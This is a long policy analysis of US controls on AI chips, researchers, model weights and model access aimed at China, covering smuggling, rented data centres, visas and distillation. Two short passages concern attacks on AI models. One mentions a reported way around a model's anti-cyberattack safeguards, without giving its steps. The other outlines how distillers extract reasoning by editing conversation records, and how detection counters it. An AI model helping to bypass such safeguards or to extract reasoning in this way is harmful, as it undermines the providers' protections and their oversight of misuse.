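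The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS stopped refusing H200 licences by default and began judging each application separately. For every two H200s sold in the United States, Nvidia could sell at most one to China. An American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. BIS said the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That is a much weaker aim than Sullivan's, since it would let China nearly match the United States.

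The arrangement lasted less than a year. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, then announced that shipments had stopped and did not explain why.

The rule of 16 November 2026 deals mainly with chips outside China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, because the government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up in China. They also need a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere that supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule's stated aim, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to make it harder for these companies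 to train advanced models on American chips.

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, an unusual step that points to a dispute inside the government. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that four agencies, but not the Commerce Department, had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all export laws.

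### The five premises

The case for the controls, in its strongest form, has five steps:

1. What a model can do depends on compute.
2. Ideas cross borders more easily than chips.
3. China cannot make, smuggle or rent enough chips to replace the ones it cannot buy.
4. The resulting delay is worth having.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

Each of the five steps depends on the earlier ones, so a critic has to refute only one to defeat the argument. "Enough" also means something different for each aim that officials have given.

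If the aim is to keep AI away from the Chinese military, export controls would have to stop shipments of about twenty chips, which no border control can reliably do. Anyone can download Moonshot's K3, and about twenty H200s have enough memory to hold it. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that even small quantities of advanced chips could strengthen a rival's forces. Facial recognition, one of the uses that worried officials in 2022, needs far less computing than K3.

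Suppose instead that the aim is to keep Chinese companies behind in training frontier models. These companies need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the buildings and power to run them, and more chips every year. A control that misses a tenth of the chips can still work, because losing the other nine tenths would slow the companies down. The case for the controls is therefore much stronger as a way to slow frontier development than as a way to disarm an army, although officials first justified them on military grounds.

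The premise about compute is the least controversial. A model's error falls predictably as compute grows, and most of OpenAI's research compute goes to experiments that no outsider sees. The main uncertainty is how much compute a particular capability needs, since better methods and data keep lowering the amount.

### Why Chinese inventions do not refute the argument

The argument for chip export controls assumes that ideas spread more easily than chips, not that Chinese researchers cannot invent frontier methods. Many commentators confused these two claims when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. They concluded that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company short of chips had invented its own methods and nearly matched an American model.

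If Chinese developers did not know how to train a frontier model, another hundred thousand chips would help them little, and a ban would do them little harm. The more they know, the more they could do with extra chips and the more a shortage hurts them. The argument therefore requires that Chinese companies have good methods, but it does not matter whether they read about a method, copied it or invented it. DeepSeek's invention of MLA and GRPO supports the premise about ideas, and it is strong evidence against the view that American companies will stay ahead because Chinese ones cannot innovate.

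The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same reasoning in January 2025. It wrote that the design and code of AI models are often public or easy to reverse-engineer, whereas training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips. It concluded that controls should cover chips and the weights of trained models.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published days after R1 came out. He wrote that the cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling for years, and that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what that trend predicted. He argued that companies spend the savings on training smarter models, so efficiency does not reduce demand for chips. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would gain from stricter controls, but Amodei's claim about spending has held up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's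 spending on compute has kept growing by a factor of three or four a year.

Chinese inventions could still weaken the argument by making capability depend less on compute. If Chinese companies developed secret methods that made up for missing chips, a tenfold shortage might set them back very little. So far they have published most of their best-known methods, and American developers have adopted several of them, as Nvidia did with GRPO and narrow experts. A published method makes both sides' chips more productive without changing the ratio between them. The controls are therefore more effective while Chinese companies keep publishing.

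The premise that ideas travel more easily than chips is also true only on average. Unpublished training methods and the know-how to run huge clusters travel less easily than papers. To the extent that lacking this knowledge holds Chinese companies back, part of the American lead does not come from chip controls, and lifting the controls would not remove that part.

### Can China make enough chips?

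*United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal summary of the 2022 rule, explains that the policy looked feasible because every advanced chip in the world had some connection to American technology, so US law could apply to it, and because China had no equal substitute.

Huawei's Ascend chips have since become a partial substitute, but they were partly made abroad. US officials told the researcher Gregory Allen in early 2025 that the Taiwanese company TSMC had made more than two million of the main pieces of the Ascend 910B, and that these had reached Huawei despite the controls. Counting Ascend chips as Chinese-made therefore overstates what Chinese factories could produce on their own at the time.

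BIS also tried to keep other countries from using the chips. In May 2025 it issued guidance that treats the use of several Ascend models anywhere in the world as a violation of US rules, according to Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025).

The main shortage is now in high-bandwidth memory, which BIS began controlling in December 2024. Huawei has far less of it than Nvidia. Chinese analysts also cite the machines that print the finest circuits as a bottleneck. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) quotes the industry analyst Xiang Ligang, who expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper with strong reason to play down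 the effect of American controls, so the admission carries some weight.

Tao also reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, increased its monthly capacity by about 10% in a year. That figure includes all kinds of chips, even simple ones for cars and appliances, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

Chinese chips are a better substitute for running models than for training them. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend to run the model. Less than a year later Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Chinese chips had become good enough for a large training run, although LongCat was not a frontier model.

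Even a chip that only runs models helps with training indirectly, because a company can serve customers on Ascend chips and keep its Nvidia chips for research. DeepSeek's V4-Pro already runs on several Ascend systems through vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Tao quotes another analyst, Chen Jing, who says Ascend chips and those of the Chinese company Cambricon can handle many of the tasks for which companies wanted the H200. If Chen is right, the end of H200 sales will affect Chinese research less than the sales figures suggest.

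Those sales figures were still large compared with Chinese production. If an H200 cost about $30,000, sales of $2.4 billion would amount to about 80,000 chips. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, so a single quarter of licensed sales would have added about as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site has. The true number of chips was probably lower, because some of the money would have paid for other equipment. Even so, American licences were one of China's main sources of advanced chips in 2026.

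### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If China had 15% of the world's AI computing, the share Epoch AI found among supercomputers, it probably had around 1.4 million H100-equivalents in early 2025. Counting each smuggled chip as one H100, the middle estimate is roughly a tenth of that total, and the lowest is less than 1%.

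Individual cases confirm that the trade exists and can be large. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to send at least $160 million of H100s and H200s abroad, some of them to China. At $30,000 each, that would be around 5,000 chips. We can't tell from such cases which end of the range is right, because prosecutors see only the schemes that are discovered.

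Buyers of smuggled chips also pay more than legal buyers, get no repairs from Nvidia, and may receive chips in small batches that are hard to combine into one cluster. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips with fast connections in one place, and large clusters are hard to hide. Smuggling therefore helps a university laboratory or a military unit more than a company that wants to train a frontier model.

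### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use American chips without smuggling them by renting them in another country and sending its data there. BIS had asked for public comments on rented computing in October 2023 but took three years to act broadly on it.

The delay weakened the policy. Between May 2025 and November 2026 the government neither enforced the worldwide licence rule nor replaced it, and AsiaOne reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies in that time. Data centres in Thailand and Malaysia, for example, supplied Chinese companies with computing power for training. Johnson wrote that reports also linked Megaspeed to $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips. At $40,000 per chip, a figure that allows for newer models and servers, that would be about 300,000 chips. Some may have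 gone to China, and the company could have rented others to customers from anywhere.

The new rule sets its limit in units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 15,800. The rule applies to data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, which is

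12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 chips with the same peak speed. With 760 chips it would have needed five months, and V3 dates from 2024. The limit is therefore low enough to rule out legal frontier training without a licence, if BIS can enforce it.

Much of the rule is meant to prevent evasion. It counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting its work among several sites that operate as one. It also applies when a data centre switches from other customers to Chinese ones, as Morrison Foerster explains. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

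Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that American companies can ship chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence, provided monthly reports are filed. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt too. The same chips can also train language models, so this exemption works only if data-centre operators check what their customers are doing.

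Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company. The Chinese companies' reaction suggests the same, since Moonshot expects to release major models much less often if it loses its capacity abroad. The companies' dependence on rented chips means that China had not found enough chips at home by late 2026, and that the controls of the previous four years had left a large part of the supply open.

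### What the controls have achieved so far

Chinese developers say they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in their December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put vast amounts into research. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

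Executives have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, since it excuses a late product and makes a good one look more impressive. Lin's remark about research compute is harder to dismiss because it agrees with Epoch AI's estimates of how much more the American companies spend. Of the three executives, only Liang tries to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of having less money, and he does not succeed.

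The timing of the controls also makes their effect hard to measure. They began a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is no earlier period of chatbot competition for comparison. One can only ask how the lag would change if China had more chips.

In the simple formula for converting a gap in chips into a gap in time, halving the follower's chips lengthens the lag by

ln(2) ÷ ln(c × a) years

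where c is the yearly growth in compute and a the yearly growth in efficiency. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency between 1.6-fold and tenfold, each halving costs the follower two to four months. The size of the original gap makes no difference.

Applying this requires a guess at how many chips China would have had without the controls. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China would therefore have held 25% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025 and the United States 65%, the American advantage would have been 2.6 to 1. The actual shares were 15% and 75%, an advantage of 5 to 1. On that assumption, the controls roughly halved China's capacity relative to the United States and added two to four months to its lag.

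This is a rough illustration, and the 25% could be too high or too low. Chinese companies might have bought more chips after ChatGPT made them valuable, or fewer, because they have less money to invest than Google or Microsoft. But the result is a plausible size for the effect. It is a large part of the lag, which estimates for 2026 put at four to eight months, but much less than the freeze in China's development that some hoped for.

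Critics point out that the lag has shown no clear upward trend since 2024. Supporters reply that the controls have not been fairly tested. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's chips in early 2025 included some that the rules had never banned, some that arrived before a ban, and probably some that were smuggled. Chips also last for several years, so a company that stocked up in 2023 would feel the shortage only when rivals moved to much larger clusters. Both replies are reasonable, but a policy that has had gaps for four years may have them for four more, and it is fair to judge the controls as the government enforces them.

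The coming year should provide a better test. If the lag stays around six months through 2027 even though China loses its rented chips, chips matter less than supporters believe. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because the rule on data centres and the American companies' new safeguards against distillation took effect at about the same time.

### Whether a few months are worth having

How much a delay of a few months matters depends on what happens in that time. Amodei expected companies to build AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought this would take millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems for a while. He thought this temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better ones.

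That last step is the most important and the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that better AI does not yet speed up research enough for progress to feed on itself, although they think the effect is growing. If research keeps getting faster but never reaches that point, a rival four months behind stays roughly four months behind, and the lead is worth about as much as four months of using better models.

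Cyber defence is a more immediate example. In government tests, the best American models were far better than Moonshot's K3 at exploiting real browser flaws. A software company with early access to the stronger models can find and fix flaws in its software before a rival has a model that can exploit them. A four-month lead helps if the company fixes most of its flaws in that time. It would make little difference for old equipment in hospitals and power stations, which often goes years without updates.

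Military uses mostly fall at the other extreme, because armed forces take years to buy a new system, train people to use it and change their plans around it. The delay of some months between an American model and an equally good Chinese one is short by comparison, and an older model can already do much of the work officials mentioned in 2022, such as planning supplies or analysing images. A chip shortage could still limit how many copies of a model an army or police force can run at once, but the government could give the military first claim on the country's chips.

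Chip controls limit the use of AI as well as its training. A country with fewer chips can answer fewer questions, run fewer coding agents and automate less research, even with a model as good as anyone else's. This effect does not show up in comparisons of the best models. It could become larger than the effect on training if AI agents take over a growing share of ordinary work. It is a gain for the United States only if slowing China's economy is one of the aims. In the statements of 2022 and 2023, officials gave military and human-rights reasons for the controls and no economic ones.

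### What the controls cost

The oldest objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* set out this criticism in 2022, when the United States first restricted Nvidia's sales. On this view, Chinese chip companies could not win customers because their chips were worse, and they could not improve because they had too few customers. A ban would give them the customers and revenue they lacked.

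Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, made this argument central to the company's case. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese developers who write their programs for Nvidia's chips and software depend on an American company, and they may not return if they switch to Huawei. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, and Huang left after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Neither fact makes the argument wrong, though Koren thinks the revelations have weakened Huang's case politically.

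The argument that export controls help Huawei by keeping Nvidia's chips out of China is weak while Huawei can't make enough chips. Huawei already sells everything it can produce, so it can't sell more when a competitor leaves. It may charge higher prices and get more help from customers in improving its software, but as long as memory is scarce, China can't replace most of the H200s that Nvidia doesn't sell there. The argument will get stronger as the shortage eases. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's memory advantage over Huawei to narrow from 73 times to 11 times by 2028, when a sale Nvidia loses is more likely to go to Huawei.

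The 2022 rule was also meant to block this path by restricting chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Huawei can't expand production if it can't buy the equipment, however many customers it has. Whether this works depends on how fast Chinese equipment makers improve, and the controls have brought them customers too.

China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022. It set up a large state investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan. Its regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 while Nvidia was allowed to sell it, which suggests that Beijing would have limited its dependence on Nvidia whatever Washington did. The controls probably sped up an existing programme, but nobody knows by how much. Ma Jihua, an analyst Tao interviewed, expects a long halt in H200 sales to speed up the switch to domestic chips further.

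The day after BIS announced the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry objected that the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted chip supply chains. China has also retaliated against earlier controls. In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optical equipment and weapons. It suspended the ban about a year later as part of a trade truce.

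Export controls also burden other countries. A data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers now needs an American licence for its chips unless an American company owns it, and Stan reports that the American government may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. American partners protested against the worldwide rule of January 2025. If these countries come to see the supply of American chips as unreliable, they have a reason to buy Chinese ones, although Huawei has few to spare for now.

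Strict controls have support from both parties in Congress. The House passed a bipartisan bill on remote access in January 2026. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing loopholes that China had "been exploiting for years". Michael McCaul, another Republican, expects both parties to back further legislation.

Strict controls and free sales can each be defended coherently, but policy in 2025 and 2026 has alternated between them. The government restricted the H20 and then allowed it. It opened the way for the H200, and Nvidia stopped selling it within a year. Chinese companies received perhaps tens of thousands of H200s, which reduced the delay caused by the controls. They also learned that the supply could end without explanation, which gave them the same reason to switch to Huawei as a permanent ban would have.

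## Controls on people, papers and model outputs

Chip controls don't stop a paper, a researcher or a model's answers from crossing a border. The United States has tried to restrict all three, and China restricts some of its own researchers. Most of these attempts have been narrower than the chip rules, and several lasted only days or weeks.

### Published research

American export law mostly does not restrict research papers. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover technical information as well as goods, but they exclude information that comes out of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. BIS sets out this exclusion in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The regulations define fundamental research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely,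 and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions. The principle goes back to a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985, when American officials were worried about the Soviet Union.

Under the 2018 edition of the *Code of Federal Regulations*, authors may send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, reviewers and the organisers of open conferences. BIS also advises that a collaboration limited to fundamental research can't be subject to the licensing requirements of the Entity List, the BIS blacklist that has included Huawei since 2019. An American professor can therefore write a paper with a Huawei engineer, but may need a licence to send the engineer a controlled chip for the experiments.

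The exemption ends when someone decides to keep a result secret. The result is then subject to the regulations if it is of a kind they cover. The regulations can therefore apply to roughly what the leading American companies keep secret, such as a training method that OpenAI withholds, but not to residual networks, the Transformer or GRPO, whose inventors published them.

### The sanctions clause at NeurIPS

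Sanctions, a separate body of law that the Treasury Department administers, briefly threatened to shut several Chinese companies out of NeurIPS in 2026. On 23 March the foundation that runs the conference published a handbook that tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions and linked to a government search tool. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) named Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision among the companies affected.

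The tool searches several lists. One names Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not buy, but that ban doesn't restrict reviewing papers by the companies' engineers. In 2004 the Treasury said that ordinary peer review and copy-editing were allowed even for authors under full sanctions, though rewriting a paper for them or writing one with them might not be.

The organisers reversed the policy after four days. NeurIPS (2026) says the link covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, blames a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and apologises. It describes the corrected policy as consistent with its past practice and that of ACM and IEEE, the two main professional societies in computing.

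The reaction in China continued after the mistake was corrected. The China Computer Federation had already called on researchers to stop reviewing for the conference or submitting to it. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential state-backed body, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for scholars to attend. Applicants for its projects also can't list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements, but it still accepts the papers' academic influence if Chinese scholarly societies evaluate them.

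The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that the association had kept its position despite the apology. A Chinese scientist who used to help run the reviewing told the magazine that many colleagues would not submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, so nobody has yet traced its authors. If many Chinese researchers did stay away, China's share of NeurIPS authors will fall even though no one has moved, and a talent study based on the 2026 papers would be misleading. AI collaboration between the two countries was already declining before the dispute. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that it peaked in 2019.

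### Technology shared with foreign nationals

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) calls this a deemed export and assigns people to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

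According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the deemed export rule applies to students, visiting scholars and employees on temporary visas, but not to US citizens, green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum. For people the rule covers, BIS says the employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's home country.

The rule therefore matters more for chips than for AI models. The government controls a lot of technology for making advanced chips, but most methods for training language models are uncontrolled, so a Chinese citizen can usually work on training at an American AI company without an export licence. It is hard to tell how much the rule slows research, because companies don't publish which employees they keep off which projects.

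### American visa limits

The United States has also tried to control who comes to study. In 2018 the State Department cut visas for some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics from five years to one. Sheehan and Zhuang note that there was talk of banning Chinese students altogether. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government.

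The broadest formal limit is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020 and President Biden kept. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The government has never published a list of these organisations. Undergraduates, green-card holders, spouses of US citizens and people in fields that don't serve the strategy are exempt. People on work visas are also exempt, so a company may be able to hire a graduate whom a university could not admit.

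The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 2020. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year, out of about 19,000 who start graduate degrees in science and engineering. These figures cover every technical field, and no comparable count exists for AI.

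Policy since then has been erratic. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. In September 2025 the administration put a $100,000 fee on new applications to bring in workers from abroad on H-1B visas, the usual route into American technology companies. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that people on O-1 visas, which are for those with extraordinary ability, should be safe, but the student was not sure what Trump would do.

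Nobody knows how many AI researchers all this has kept away. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking University had become very hard to find. Fear and good job offers from companies like ByteDance may each explain part of that.

### Who gains when a ban stops 100 researchers?

Suppose a visa ban keeps out 100 Chinese researchers who would have had the same careers as the 100 that Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019. Without the ban, the United States would have 87 of them six years later, and China would have ten with American experience. With the ban, the United States would have none, and China would have all 100 if they stayed home.

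The ban can still make sense if the ten are worth much more to China than people who never left. Let k be the number of home-trained researchers that one returnee is worth, and count a researcher lost to the United States as equal to one gained by China. The ban then helps the United States only if

10k > 100 + 87

so k has to be above 18.7. If everyone who is turned away goes to a third country such as Canada or Singapore, China gains nobody and the threshold falls to 8.7. That is the most favourable case for the ban, and each returnee still has to be worth about nine other people.

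The security argument for the ban is that some returnees are worth many home-trained researchers. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. The average value of the ten is a poor guide when one person can matter that much. If the other nine were worth one home-trained researcher each, Yang would have to be worth about 178 to justify the ban, which is not absurd for the founder of a leading AI company.

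But a ban's effect should be judged against what Yang would have done without going to Pittsburgh. Yang had already graduated from Tsinghua and would still have had the same talent and ambition under a ban. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek without having studied abroad. A ban denies China only what American training and contacts added. That loss would surely matter, but it would be smaller than losing all of Moonshot.

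Some of those who stay are exceptional too. Three of the 87 who stayed started companies in the United States, compared with two of the ten who returned, so the ban would have deprived the country of three founders in order to hinder two. These numbers are too small to show which group produces more founders.

The return rate is the weakest part of the calculation. The 2019 group made its choices when there were fewer good AI jobs in China, and the Texas student who spoke to KrASIA guessed that 30% of the Chinese AI researchers around them now go back. If 30% return, k only has to exceed 5.7, and if half return, it has to exceed 3. The case for a ban therefore gets stronger as America becomes less attractive to researchers, even if the government itself is frightening them away.

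Researchers can also steal secrets and pass them on without moving home. Sheehan argued to KrASIA that researchers from China do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that whatever some of them steal could hardly be worth as much. Nobody can check that judgement, and one stolen training method might be worth many papers. Still, a new doctoral student has no access to a company's secrets, and Linwei Ding, who stole Google's chip files, was an employee. Better security at the companies would address that risk more directly than controls on student visas do.

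Based on the 2019 figures, a general ban would help China. A rule like the 2020 proclamation is easier to defend because it targets people with links to military research, though where someone studied is a poor guide to what they will do next.

### China's limits, visas and grants

China's government also worries about know-how leaving with people. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that America might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Soon afterwards *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These are press reports of unpublished instructions, so it is unclear who is exempt and how strictly the limits apply.

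At the same time, China is trying to attract researchers. Since October 2025, its K visa has let young foreign graduates in science and technology come without an employer's invitation. A national fund for outstanding young scientists from overseas gives researchers under 40 between one and three million yuan (very roughly $140,000 to $420,000) if they give up their foreign posts and work in China for at least three years.

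China's recruitment of foreigners has had little visible effect at the top of the field, since only a few percent of the elite AI researchers in China took their first degrees abroad. Grants probably matter more to Chinese scientists abroad who are considering a return. The travel limits work against the grants, because a researcher in California who hears that DeepSeek's staff have had their passports taken away has a reason not to join them.

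### Model weights

The worldwide chip rule of January 2025 also covered model weights. According to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. That is about 30 times what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for V3. The government would normally have approved applications for allied countries and refused all others.

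The rule had large exemptions. It did not cover open-weight models, because they are published, or any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced open one. A big open release, possibly even a Chinese one, could therefore have freed American companies' closed models from control. Permanent employees of companies based in the United States or allied countries could work with the weights whatever their nationality, so a Chinese engineer at Google would not have needed a licence.

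The rule never affected weights because the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, just as companies were due to start complying. Even in force, it would have constrained only companies that applied for licences. It would not have stopped spies from stealing weights or Chinese companies from releasing their own.

Beijing encourages such releases. The State Council's August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy supports open-source communities and suggests that universities give students credit for contributing to them. In July 2026, while American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying, Xi Jinping called for "openness" in AI (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

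It is unclear how much of the openness comes from the government. A company with few chips and little name recognition abroad gains users by letting others run its models, and would have done so without a government plan. Alibaba has kept several of its strongest Qwen models closed, which suggests that companies decide case by case. Open releases are also compatible with travel limits, because a release gives away one model while the people who know how to make the next one stay in the country.

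### When using a model counted as an export

In June 2026 the US government went beyond controls on model weights and restricted who could use two models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly identify which customers were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

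Officials were worried about hacking, not copying, because they had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that two weeks later the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and that it withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June. By that date Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had sued.

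The order relied on a new reading of the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the underlying code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

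Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument for treating access as an export, which is that a rival can train on a model's answers (distillation), so providing them might amount to handing over the technology. The essay finds this argument weak, by analogy with ordinary software. Export law does not treat giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Copying a model through its answers is similarly laborious and incomplete.

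The order lasted 18 days, and there is no evidence that it slowed any Chinese developer. But it showed customers abroad that they could suddenly lose access to an American model, which gives them a reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model as a backup.

### Company defences against distillation

A contract that forbids distillation does little to stop a buyer in another country who uses a false name, so OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on technical defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defences Anthropic announced in October 2026.

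A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for training other models, and a distiller can try to extract it by editing the record of an earlier conversation before sending it back. Anthropic now restricts such edits and prevents its older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. A two-stage detector looks for bulk extraction. Suspected distillers get lower usage limits or lose their accounts, and may have to pay for requests that return nothing useful.

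Anthropic reports that these measures cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. The percentage measures the reduction in extracted text, not in the capability rivals gain, and final answers are still useful to them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its researchers used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, whose raw reasoning was hidden, to make 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models. Five thousand questions would be hard to notice in a busy customer's traffic.

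The defences also catch innocent users. Anthropic says its detector's false-alarm rate is under 0.1%. If that is a share of accounts, and 100 in every million accounts belong to distillers, the detector could flag up to 1,000 honest customers for those 100 distillers. Anthropic acknowledges the lost revenue and disruption. It has urged other American providers to adopt similar measures, because distillers can otherwise move to the service with the weakest defences. The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, reported by The Business Times, is still the best sign that such measures work.

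### Government responses to distillation

Distillation itself is legal. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026) explains why existing American law is poorly suited to stopping fraudulent distillation. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who break into systems, but prosecutors can rarely reach suspects abroad. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company would have to prove that particular answers gave a rival's model a particular ability. A White House memorandum now classifies foreign distillation campaigns as a threat to national security.

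The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would use sanctions and export controls against foreign companies that distil American models without permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (2026), though 虎嗅网 had reported earlier in July that the whole House had passed it. It was not law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to enact it.

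Critics cited by 蕃新聞 object that the bill defines the offence largely by whether someone broke a company's terms of service, so a company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. These critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want public evidence for each name on the bill's proposed list of offenders, since the accusations would come mostly from the companies. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that a separate bipartisan bill would have the government write guidance on defending against distillation.

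Diplomacy has achieved little. In July 2026 Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, AsiaOne reported. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to get cheap models into factories, but does not tell anyone to copy American ones.

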